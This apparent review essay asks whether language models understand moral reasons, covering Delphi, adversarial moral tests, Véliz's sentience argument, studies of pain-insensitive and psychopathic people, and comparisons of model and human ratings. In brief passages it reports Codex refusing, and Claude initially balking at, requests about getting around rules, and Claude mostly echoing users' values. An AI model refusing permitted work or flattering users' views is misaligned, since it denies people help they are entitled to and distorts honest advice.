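Delphi, released in 2021, gave brief verdicts on short descriptions of acts that users typed in. Its developers had further trained a language model on what Oh and Demberg count as five benchmarks of moral reasoning. Such benchmarks typically pair short descriptions with people's judgements of them, as ETHICS does.

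The objection to a system like Delphi is that it averages people's opinions about descriptions. Suppose 100 people read "stepping over a man with a broken ankle to get to a meeting", and 90 of them call it wrong. A model rewarded for matching the majority should learn to answer "wrong". It would then be good at predicting what people say about a sentence, which is different from understanding why the man's ankle matters. The people judged a description rather than the event, so they couldn't consider anything the description left out. Combining their answers also hides their reasons and their disagreements. If only 55 had called the act wrong, the majority verdict would still be "wrong".

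The result also depends on whose opinions are averaged. Oh and Demberg cite a study by Fraser and colleagues suggesting that Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views, for example by putting autonomy ahead of community and divinity. Averaging would produce this if the labellers held those views, but a system could also reach liberal conclusions by reasoning.

Today's chatbots can discuss a case at length and give reasons, so it is harder to dismiss them as predictors of a majority vote. But there is evidence that they echo people in other ways. IBM Think describes a study in which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, analysed more than 300,000 conversations and identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. Claude typically went along with the user's values, and the same value often appeared in both the user's message and the reply. It strongly resisted the user in only about 3% of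 conversations, mostly when a request broke Anthropic's rules. A sceptic will see this as echoing, though a human adviser helping someone organise a street party would also talk about community. Counting values doesn't show whether Claude had a reason for endorsing them.

### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues raised this uncertainty in *Nature* as the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) attributes the problem to the structure of language models, which does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays.

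Suppose a model reads that Marta walked past an injured man, and writes that she should have stopped because he was hurt and helping would have taken her little effort. The model may have based its verdict on those two facts. Or the phrase "walked past" may have produced the verdict, and the model may then have added the kind of explanation that usually follows. The text would be the same either way, so a grader would give it the same score.

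Haas and colleagues claim that existing tests can't tell us whether models merely imitate, not that they do. Press coverage can blur this distinction. IBM Think, for example, introduces the paper as one of two studies suggesting that AI systems can produce convincing ethical language without actually reasoning about morality. May described the aim more narrowly to UAB Reporter, as a warning against talk of "moral expertise" before anyone can test for it. The facsimile problem supports Cofone's flat denial no more than it supports Lazar's optimism.

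The process behind a model's answers matters even when the answers are the same, because they are known to be the same only on the cases that someone has tried. A hospital that used a model to help allocate organ transplants, an example from UAB Reporter, would eventually meet a patient unlike any in the tests. Haas and colleagues argue that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

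*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) frames the problem slightly differently, as the possibility that a model copies the surface of moral reasoning but lacks stable commitments. Testing for consistency would then be useful but not sufficient, since an answering machine plays the same message every time without understanding it.

### Tests designed to catch imitation

Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests, which try to show that a model lacks competence. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, compare these to two chess positions that look almost the same but differ by one pawn move that completely changes the tactics. A player who goes by appearances will make the same move in both. The slides also mention a well-known trick in which a tiny alteration to a photograph of a panda makes an image-recognition program label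 it a gibbon. A good moral test has to check whether a model ignores changes that matter, as the chess player does, and whether it reacts to changes that don't, as the image-recognition program does.

The example in the *Nature* paper involves artificial insemination and, in UAB Reporter's words, a father "becoming his own half-brother", which presumably means his child's half-brother. This happens if a man is infertile and his father donates the sperm, because the child he raises is then genetically his half-sibling. Any description of this family will include a man, his father, his wife and a pregnancy, so it will resemble many descriptions of incest and adultery. But nobody has had sex with a relative, and everyone may have agreed to the arrangement.

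Moore and Gottlieb present two cases in which a couple want a child and the husband doesn't know that he is infertile. In one, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone is informed and consents. A model that matched both cases to the taboo would condemn both, while one that responded to the pressure on the wife and the deception of the husband would condemn only the first.

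As a test, this pair could be stricter. Several facts change at once, and words such as "licensed" and "consent" practically announce which version is acceptable. Separating the facts gives a better set:

| Version | What matters | Mistake an imitator might make |
|---|---|---|
| The father insists on sex, and the husband doesn't know | Pressure on the wife and deception of the husband | None, because the taboo already points to the right answer |
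| The father donates through a clinic, and the husband doesn't know | Deception of the husband | Approving, because clinics sound respectable |
| The father donates through a clinic, and everyone has agreed | Everyone's informed agreement | Condemning, because the family resembles a case of incest |
| The same, but on a Tuesday | Nothing new | Changing the answer |

Familiar test items are the least useful for distinguishing a competent model from an imitator, as some invented figures show. Suppose a competent model correctly answers 95% of items of every kind, while an imitator correctly answers 95% of familiar items, 50% of unfamiliar ones, and 10% of those where the familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the model is competent by the ratio of the two success rates. That ratio is 1 for a familiar item, so even a thousand correct answers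 would leave the odds unchanged. It is 1.9 for an unfamiliar item and 9.5 for a misleading one, so three correct answers to misleading items would multiply the odds by 9.5³, or about 857.

This assumes that the items are independent, which similar items rarely are, and that testers know how an imitator would behave, which they don't. People often write about exceptions to taboos, so an imitator might do much better than 10%.

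Another approach is to keep questioning the model. Scholars of argumentation have classified common types of argument and listed critical questions for each, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* turns these questions into adversarial tests. If a model says that Marta should have stopped because the man would otherwise suffer, a tester could ask how likely it was that someone else would help. The idea is that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail when a questioner challenges specific steps in its argument. But models have also learned from many debates and cross-examinations, so a fluent answer to a critical question could be imitation too.

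Failure can also be ambiguous. Many people would recoil from the half-brother family before thinking about consent, and a model that condemns the clinic may have picked up this squeamishness. A student quoted in the slides asks whether people could prove their own competence by the standard Haas and colleagues set for models. Under the definition Haas and colleagues use, though, a verdict based on squeamishness doesn't show competence in a person either.

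### Context and disagreement

Haas and colleagues identify two further problems that make adversarial items harder to write and mark. One, which they call moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations, some of them not moral, combine to determine what someone should do. The same fact can also count differently in different settings, as a lie does when it protects a surprise party. A tester therefore has to vary combinations of facts rather than assign deception a fixed weight and check whether the model uses it.

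The other difficulty is pluralism, which UAB Reporter explains as the variation in morality across cultures and areas of life. It says the researchers think a global effort to develop culturally specific tests may eventually be necessary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a different problem with pluralism: one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding any of them consistently.

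Both difficulties affect the clinic case. Some religious traditions reject donated sperm even when everyone consents. A model that condemns the clinic might be reacting to a superficial resemblance to incest, or it might be applying one of those traditions. The tester could ask the model for its reasons, but would then have to decide whether those reasons produced the verdict.

### Test items in the training data

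Published test items create the same uncertainty in a simpler form, since the training text may have contained both the question and the answer. UAB Reporter says that language models have "essentially memorized the entire internet", which is an exaggeration but nearly true for the most famous dilemmas. People have written about these for decades, so a model can learn the standard reasons as well as the standard verdict, and asking it to explain its answer does little to show whether it understands the dilemma.

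Many of these items were also poor tests of a model. As May points out, psychologists designed them to reveal human biases and errors, and a model's weaknesses might differ. For example, a model can give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it has to choose from a list or reply in a sentence.

Writing new items helps only until they become public. The half-brother example has appeared in *Nature* and is described on a university website, so developers may include both texts in their next models' training data. Testers can keep some items secret or change the facts in others.

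A model can't answer a new item by recalling the answer, but it may still have learned a general pattern, such as that informed consent usually makes an unusual family arrangement acceptable. If that pattern leads the model to the right answer about unfamiliar families, and to a different answer when someone has lied to the husband, the model is doing much of what Hills expects of a person who understands. A sceptic who calls this imitation on a larger scale would need to say what is missing.

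## The view that understanding suffering requires feeling

On one view, language models have never felt pain or anything else, so they can't understand why the pain of the man by the bakery matters, and giving better answers wouldn't change that.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the most direct argument for this view in *Moral zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which might protect vulnerable people or betray them without ever feeling empathy, guilt or pain. She thinks algorithms already resemble it in some respects, since they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail. She argues that neither can be a moral agent because both lack sentience, which she defines as the capacity, at a minimum, to experience pleasure and pain.

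In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that something that has never felt pain could be responding to her reason. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction and does not know how aching arms feel. When people think about injuring someone, they may flinch at the memory of being hurt themselves, and Véliz thinks such feelings guide moral action. For a system that feels nothing, she writes, "values" could at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

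Kilov and colleagues asked models for nearly this kind of list. Even if a model gave the foot a sensible 55 points out of 100, Véliz could still say that the foot didn't matter to the model.

### Three claims about feeling

Véliz's argument combines three claims, which one can accept or reject separately:

- **Concepts:** something that has never felt anything can't grasp what suffering is or why it is bad.
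- **Motivation:** it might grasp that the man is suffering, but this wouldn't move it to help him.
- **Agency:** it might even help him, but it couldn't deserve praise for helping or blame for walking past.

Only the claim about concepts is about understanding. An accountant can understand why a client's fraud is wrong and still not care enough to report it. A ten-year-old may understand why stealing is wrong, although we wouldn't hold her responsible for a theft the way we would an adult.

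Véliz bases the claim about motivation on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without sentiments. If Hume was right, a model without feelings has no moral motivation. But it could still have correct beliefs about why the man needs help, so Hume's view doesn't settle whether the model understands.

Véliz's case for the claim about agency is partly practical. She considers a critic who says that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. The reply she considers more important is that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and use them escape responsibility. This is a serious worry, but we can hold a company responsible without denying that its product understands anything, just as we can hold a hospital responsible for its surgeons' mistakes. Véliz herself writes that whether an algorithm "understands" is a conceptual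 point that interests only philosophers.

Her other reply to the critic does concern understanding. She argues that an algorithm can only follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants it to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but then it wouldn't vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm would still go wrong in the next situation nobody had thought of. Testers can check this prediction with unfamiliar cases. Véliz was writing before ChatGPT, mostly about systems with a single job, such as filtering spam or choosing between job applicants. Current chatbots don't work from a programmer's list of exceptions, and they can explain why a child's tears are a poor reason to skip a vaccination.

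Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it differently. This no longer describes how chatbots behave. Lazar recalls looking for people who had asked online how to get around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex refused to help. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained why and agreed once he had addressed its concerns. Véliz could reply that Lazar's reasons changed Claude's output without mattering to Claude. That may be true, but then her argument depends on the premise that Claude feels nothing, and Claude's behavior does little to support her conclusion.

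She admits she can't prove this premise, but says she can't prove rocks aren't sentient either, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims algorithms are sentient. Asking the model won't help, because its training text is full of people describing their feelings.

Even if models feel nothing, showing that they lack the concept of pain takes another step. Knowing what a broken ankle feels like is different from knowing that its pain is a reason to help. A model without feelings lacks the first kind of knowledge by definition. Hills's six abilities concern the second, since they involve following, giving and applying reasons. Véliz would answer that something that has never hurt can use the word "pain" but doesn't know what it means, so it can't see why pain is a reason for anything. The two views disagree mainly about whether the second kind of knowledge requires the first, and it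 is hard to see how a written test could settle that.

### What critics of artificial empathy deny

Writers on health care often say that AI can't have empathy, but many concede that it could understand a good deal. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, distinguish cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) from emotional empathy (having an emotional response of one's own) and motivational empathy (which leads one to help). They accept that AI may become quite good at the cognitive kind. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* goes further and notes projections that AI may soon match or surpass people at recognising emotional states. The models' high scores on emotional intelligence tests therefore don't contradict either paper.

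Montemayor and colleagues instead deny that AI can have emotional empathy, and they warn that a machine with only cognitive empathy might be "psychopathic". They describe patients who anxiously mention that a headache "just kept coming back" and reveal more only when the doctor seems to recognize how much this matters. A doctor's emotional response to the patient's anxiety guides what she should ask next.

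The view that understanding suffering requires feeling is partly a claim about moral sensitivity. Montemayor and colleagues say that people know from shared experience what is important in a situation and can pick it out from irrelevant information. If this required emotional experience, a system without such experience should do it badly. The consistent lists of relevant features in the experiment by Lazar's group are evidence against that requirement, but the experiment used only text, which may leave out the patient's tone of voice.

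In response to results like this, Montemayor and colleagues say that an AI system could be right only by accident, because no intention to help directs its attention. But "by accident" is a strange description of a system that reliably gets the right answer. They seem to mean that its success doesn't come from caring about the patient, which repeats the claim about motivation.

They also say that their argument doesn't depend on conscious experience. The person receiving empathy has to feel something, but the person giving it "needs no qualitative states". The giver needs the right kind of attention to the other person and the motives that come with it. They would therefore deny empathy even to a conscious machine built from computer chips. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that selecting what matters is rooted in biological experiences. Either way, they give little support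 to Véliz's claim that one must have felt pain to understand it.

A different objection is about what the recipient gains from empathy. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that an AI system's response requires no sacrifice from the system, and so doesn't show that the recipient has any unique importance. If Marta gives up her meeting to sit with the man, he learns something about how much he matters to her, which he couldn't learn from a chatbot's kind message.

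Anat Perry and her colleagues later tested how much this matters to people in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025). People found the same AI-generated response more supportive and caring when they thought a person had written it. The result can't show whether the AI understood the situation, because the text was the same in both conditions and only the participants' beliefs about who wrote it differed.

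*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* replies that requiring feeling sets a higher standard than health care normally does. Empathy there usually means understanding what a patient feels and communicating that understanding, which an AI system could plausibly do. The point about the definition is fair, but a patient who wants someone to worry about her may not be satisfied with this kind of empathy.

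### People who cannot feel pain

Véliz says that having a sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough to sympathise with someone in a kind of pain one has never experienced. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Someone who has never felt physical pain at all is a harder case.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition that had deprived them of most ordinary experiences of pain. In *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the study, Neurocritic (2006) reports that none of the twelve patients winced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them with pins, pinched them or applied heat of 50°C.

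The patients and a comparison group first rated imaginary painful situations from short descriptions, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito. The two groups' ratings of other people's pain did not differ. The patients also judged pain from facial expressions about as well as the comparison group did.

Then both groups watched videos of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a boxer badly straining his ankle. The clips showed the accident but no visible or audible reaction to the pain. This time the patients' ratings were significantly lower and varied more. Their unpleasant emotional responses to the clips were also weaker.

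The obvious explanation for the difference is that the descriptions contained most of the information needed to judge the pain. Anyone who has heard people talk about dentists knows that drilling without a painkiller is terrible, and the description includes the lack of a painkiller. People can likewise learn that a grimace indicates pain. In the videos, the patients had to judge from the fall itself how much it hurt, while other people could draw on the pain of their own falls.

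A language model is always in roughly the position of the patients when they read descriptions. It has read a huge number of accounts by people who have been hurt, so a language-only test may not reveal what it lacks, if it lacks anything. The twelve patients would have looked entirely normal on such a test. Marta's vignette is a little closer to the videos, since it says that the foot points sideways and never mentions pain, but many people have written about what that means as well. A closer parallel would be to show models silent clips of unusual accidents and compare their ratings with those of people who had been in similar accidents.

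The study still doesn't show that the patients failed to understand why pain matters. The researchers asked them how much an accident hurt, and a person can get this wrong while being sure that hurting people is bad. Someone who has never drunk alcohol may misjudge how ill a hungover friend feels and still know to look after him. The researchers conclude that normal experience of pain "is not necessarily required for perceiving and feeling empathy for others' pain". They add that people without that experience might greatly underestimate what others feel, especially when emotional cues are missing.

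Véliz states that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experiential knowledge of pain. If the patients understand it, this statement is too strong. She could still defend her broader requirement of sentience, because the patients can presumably feel lonely or frightened, and can enjoy a good meal. They may work out what an injury is like from other unpleasant experiences.

Other findings support this reply. Danziger and colleagues found that patients with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, but found no such link in the comparison group. In 2009, Nicolas Danziger and two other researchers scanned patients' brains while the patients watched similar material. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy, reports that observing pain activated two regions, one of them the anterior insula, in both the patients and the comparison group. The British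 Psychological Society reports that patients with higher empathy scores had stronger activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. The researchers suggested that this activity might compensate for being unable to simulate the sensation.

So the patients seem to make up for one missing feeling partly by using others. This shows that a person can understand suffering without having felt pain, but it is weak evidence about a system that has no feelings. Marco Loggia, a neuroscientist quoted in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, asks how a man can understand menstrual pain and suggests that the answer may lie in the same brain regions, but a man has felt other kinds of pain that he can draw on.

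### People who feel little for others

Psychopathy is closer to what critics fear in models. Psychopaths can feel pain, but they show little remorse or sympathy and often mistreat others. Psychologists once described them as knowing the words but not the music, which is roughly how proponents of the feeling view describe chatbots. Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency, because they can discuss moral arguments and report what others think is wrong without holding any moral convictions themselves.

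Psychologists have tested whether psychopaths do know the words. They often use the distinction between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, which the Turing test with GPT-4 also drew on. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three say talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but hitting isn't, whatever the teacher says. The idea is that a child who makes this distinction sees that the other child's pain is a reason not to hit, even if the teacher permits it.

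In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. Unlike the comparison patients, they failed to make the distinction. They tended to say that even breaches of convention were wrong whatever an authority said, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. They also referred to the victim's welfare less often when explaining their answers.

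The usual explanation, that people without empathy can't see why harming someone differs from breaking a rule, would explain the opposite mistake at least as well. Patients in a secure hospital also have good reason to sound strict, because appearing to approve of any wrongdoing might delay their release. The sample was small, and *Psychopaths and blame* calls this account of psychopaths' moral capacities highly controversial.

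In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a task in which prisoners couldn't look good by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners, who varied in their degree of psychopathy, that half of the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to say which. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, though some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is weaker than showing that they do know. Telling the prisoners that half the acts were wrong also gave them a hint.

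The two studies give reason for caution about judging models by their moral verdicts. A person who cares very little about victims may be able to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, so a model's success at the same task is weak evidence that it cares. Failure may also be weak evidence that it doesn't, because developers train chatbots to avoid seeming to approve of harm, and this could make them too strict in the same way as Blair's patients. Blair's finding about explanations suggests checking what a model says about the victim when it explains its verdicts, but a chatbot trained on many considerate explanations will probably mention the victim whether or not it cares.

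Verdict tests also tend to fail to distinguish knowing what society condemns from condemning it oneself. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's knowledge of social standards, it should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. According to the review, the results suggest that knowledge and personal standards both play a role. When a tester asks a model whether Marta was wrong, "yes" could be a report of what most people think. Asking for the model's personal view may not help, since it isn't clear that the model has one apart from what it learned to say in training.

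Results also depend on which cases a test uses. Several studies found no effect of psychopathy on judgements about standard dilemmas involving harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that these dilemmas test abstract principles and weren't designed to isolate judgements about causing distress. In that study, participants judged physically harming people and frightening them separately, and psychopathy mainly affected judgements about frightening them. A test for models that mostly used cases of physical injury might therefore miss a weakness in judging threats and humiliation.

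Some psychopaths threaten and injure people, which gives us reason to think they lack something even when their moral verdicts are normal. The comparable evidence for a model would be how it acts when nobody has asked for a moral judgement. But even clear indifference would mainly support the claim about motivation, because a psychopath who threatens someone because he knows it will terrify them has understood something about fear.

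### What competent models would mean for sentimentalism

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement depends on feeling, and Hume is its best-known defender. Lazar asks whether a non-sentient system with moral competence would be a counterexample. The answer depends on the version of sentimentalism.

Some sentimentalists claim that emotions produce people's moral judgements. A competent model without feelings would show that there is another way to reach the same judgements, but it wouldn't refute this claim, because people might still reach theirs through emotion.

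Others say that the judgement itself is a feeling, so thinking Marta acted wrongly means disapproving of what she did. They can protect this theory by denying that a model without feelings makes moral judgements at all, however good its answers are. But suppose the model changes its verdict on Marta when the man only has a pebble in his shoe, and applies the right reason to Dev's case. A sentimentalist who denies that this involves moral judgement has to explain what the missing feeling would add, other than letting us call the model's answers moral judgements.

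A third group holds that feelings determine which acts are wrong. On one version, an act is wrong if it would arouse disapproval in an informed and impartial observer. A model could learn to predict that disapproval without feeling any, much as a colour-blind greengrocer could sort tomatoes with a colour meter. So a model that did this well would not be evidence against this form of sentimentalism.

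The greengrocer's meter also suggests a more general defence. Somebody who could see colours had to calibrate the meter, and a language model learns about morality from people who had feelings and wrote about them. Even if the model now judges well without feeling anything, feeling may have been necessary for anyone to arrive at those judgements. To rule this out, we would need a system that developed moral competence without learning from creatures that feel, and today's language models all learn from human writing. But anyone who offers this defence gives up the claim about concepts, because they accept that a system without feelings could inherit the understanding from those who have them.

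Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, that a model's moral judgements might depend on internal circuits that function like emotions. Researchers have begun to look for such states in models. Suppose they found one that arose whenever a text described an injury, and that suppressing it stopped the model from treating injuries as reasons to help. A sentimentalist could reasonably claim this as support, since a system trained to predict text would have come to rely on something like sympathy.

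It would fit Véliz's view less well. If the state played the role of an emotion without being felt, it would be doing what she says only sentience can do. If the model felt it, her premise that algorithms aren't sentient would be false. A model might also represent emotions only because it has to predict what emotional people will write. Its state on reading about Marta's guilt could then represent her guilt without being anything like guilt of its own.

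## Whether agreement with people or experts measures understanding

Because of the facsimile problem, a model can agree with people without understanding the cases as they do. Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because the people may be wrong. Yet Snoswell and colleagues found that most tests compare a model's answers with people's. What a match can show depends on how researchers measure it and whose answers they use as the standard.

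### Correlation and agreement

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's. The acts rated ranged from yelling at a server to physically harming someone. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, and the result held across ages and genders. This influential early result raised the possibility that models could replace the participants in some psychology experiments.

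A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If x and y are the two raters' scores, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, it is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here are five invented ratings, from 0 (fine) to 10 (terrible):

| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Marta arrives four minutes late for her meeting | 1 | 4 |
| She blames a bus that she didn't take | 2 | 5 |
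| She eats a colleague's lunch | 3 | 7 |
| She walks past the injured man | 5 | 9 |
| She laughs at him as she walks past | 6 | 10 |

The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings is 0.99, but the model's are 3.6 points higher on average. The model rates arriving late as worse than people rate stealing a lunch. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because its formula subtracts each rater's average before comparing the ratings.

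A wide range of acts also makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose people rate three rude acts 1, 2 and 3, and three violent acts 8, 9 and 10. A model that gives every rude act a 2 and every violent act a 9 would reach a correlation of 0.97 without distinguishing between acts of the same kind. GPT-3.5 may have done far better, but we can't tell from a correlation of 0.95.

In *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues examined the differences between models' and people's ratings as well as the correlation. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's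 in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse, and they used little of the rating scale.

Some of this could come from comparing a single rater with an average. If half the participants rate an act 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose. Disagreement pulls averages towards the middle, so a model that answered like one ordinary participant might look extreme compared with the averages.

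The gaps between human and model ratings matter a lot to a psychologist who wants to replace participants with a model. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks understanding, since someone can think worse of theft than most people do and still know why it is wrong. The model's use of only a narrow part of the scale is more worrying, because judging how much something matters is one of the abilities in question.

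### The same answers for different reasons

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) investigated which facts the judgements depended on. It used 62 moral dilemmas and 144 stories about causes from 24 cognitive-science papers that had varied a few facts at a time. In one dilemma, a teenager is about to accidentally set off explosives that will bring a building down on himself and a crowd. The only way to stop him is to drop a cinder block on his head, which will kill him. The researchers asked 25 people about each story, and 72% of those who read this one said dropping the block was permissible.

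They first measured overall agreement by classing answers as yes, no or ambiguous (between 40% and 60% saying yes) and counting how often a model's answer fell into the same class as the people's. GPT-4 did best on the moral dilemmas, matching on 41.9%, compared with 26.6% for the much older GPT-2. But always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, because people's answers to 29 of the 62 dilemmas were ambiguous. GPT-4 did better than chance on the dilemmas where people leaned clearly one way. Given one where most people permitted the action and one where most didn't, it would rank them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

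Nie and colleagues then estimated how much each fact counted. For inevitable harm, for example, they calculated:

Δ = (share of "yes" when the harm was inevitable) − (share of "yes" when it was avoidable)

If people said yes 70% of the time when the victim would have died anyway and 50% when he wouldn't have, Δ would be 0.2. A Δ of zero would mean that this fact made no difference on average. Doing the same for models showed where they differed from people:

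| Fact about the dilemma | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The act saves the person doing it, as well as others | More willing to permit it | GPT-4 leaned the other way |
| The act uses personal force, such as a push | Less willing | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were similar |
| The harm is a side effect, not the means of saving others | More willing | No model showed a clear preference |

Overall agreement can hide such differences. For example, people might permit a harmful act only if the harm was inevitable and nobody had to push the victim, while a model considers only whether the harm was inevitable. The model would then disagree with people only about inevitable harms that involve a push. If the test contains few such cases, the model will still score high.

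Misreading the stories doesn't seem to explain why the best model, GPT-4, judged some of them differently from people. Nie and colleagues asked it to explain its judgments on ten moral dilemmas where it had differed, and none of its explanations contradicted the facts, though ten is a small sample. They also thought that the larger models tended to apply the same principle whatever the circumstances, but this too was based on a limited number of examples.

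The table still can't show which answers were better. Nie and colleagues suggest that people may want models to favour others over themselves, even though participants leaned towards saving themselves. It is also debatable whether pushing someone to his death is worse than killing him with a switch. A model that judged the two alike might have missed something important or avoided a human bias.

Agreement also does not always rise with capability. In MoCa, larger models generally agreed with people more. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. It used vignettes based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Relative to people, most models gave more weight to care and fairness than to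 loyalty, authority and sanctity. If agreement measured understanding, these developers' models would understand less as they became more capable. It seems more likely that training changed which values the models favoured.

### When the people disagree

A majority vote is a poor standard when people disagree, because it treats careful and careless annotators alike. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a statistical method to estimate how reliable each annotator was. Nearly 700 annotators had labeled more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages for whether they expressed care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

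The method treats the correct label as unknown. The probability that text i has label k is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by the probability that each annotator j would have given the answer they did:

Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(answer given | k)

Suppose 30% of texts express care. Ana marks a text as expressing care, and Ben doesn't. Ana correctly marks 90% of the texts that express care and wrongly marks 5% of the others, while Ben correctly marks 50% and wrongly marks 10%. A vote would be tied. The method starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, then multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 for Ana's yes and by 0.5/0.9 for Ben's no, which gives odds of about 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81%. Ana's yes counts for much more than Ben's no because she rarely marks a text by mistake. In practice, the method estimates the labels and the annotators' error rates together.

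Skorski and Landowska treated Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick as additional annotators alongside people. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral content, while people missed 52.7%. They also wrongly found moral content in 16.1% of the texts without it, compared with 10.1% for people.

The models marked more moral content than the human annotators did, and may have noticed more. One post asked whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator found moral content in it, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Another post complained that a therapist had betrayed a patient's confidence. Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the post treated confidentiality as sacred. An independent expert reviewed a selection of such cases and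 agreed with the models in most of them. However, the prompt told the models that they were experts in moral psychology and asked about each foundation by name, which encourages finding something. The human annotators' guidelines warned against unfounded speculation about what an author meant.

The standard also depended partly on the models. The news collection has about 1.3 human labels per passage, so a model's own label could strongly influence the estimate of the correct one. The results were less impressive when the question was only whether a text had any moral content. On the Reddit comments, which trained coders had labelled, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom.

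Even a perfect score on this task would show only that a model can tell which values a writer is expressing. A speechwriter can do the same for an audience whose values he rejects. This ability is some evidence of moral sensitivity, but the task doesn't require the model to decide whether anyone acted wrongly.

### Whether certainty shows a poorer grasp

Models also differ from people in how often they commit to an answer. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper from December 2025, tested this with sacred values, meaning ones that people are reluctant to trade for money or convenience. They used three kinds of choice:

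- **Taboo:** a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit.
- **Routine:** two ordinary values, such as a better-paid job against a shorter commute.
- **Tragic:** two sacred values, such as workers' safety against reducing pollution.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 each completed fifteen trials in April 2025. The models rated tragic choices much harder than taboo ones (4.69 against 2.30 on average), as people had in an earlier study. People had also found tragic choices harder than routine ones, but the models rated the two about equally. People had split roughly evenly between the options in a tragic choice, while the models chose the same option, protecting workers or preventing floods, in 52 of the 60 trials.

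The models described the decision as hard but nearly always made it the same way, which Hubbard and colleagues compare to crocodile tears. But a decision can be hard even if it is made the same way each time. A doctor who always treats the sicker of two patients first may find the choice painful every time.

The models may also simply have generally preferred whichever option came first. The usual choice in the tragic cases was option 1, and Hubbard and colleagues don't report swapping the order. In the routine cases, the models often stayed at the midpoint of the scale, but they chose option 1 in 26 of the 29 trials in which they took a side.

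*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports larger comparisons between models and people. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a few facts about two patients who needed the same kidney, and the models had to choose which patient would get it. The scenarios and human answers came from earlier studies.

In 14 scenarios about age, drinking and dependants, people went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time. Among the models with reported figures, the equivalent rate was between 0.2% and 6.2%. The models tended to agree with people when one patient had the advantage in every respect, but often went against the majority in cases that divided people.

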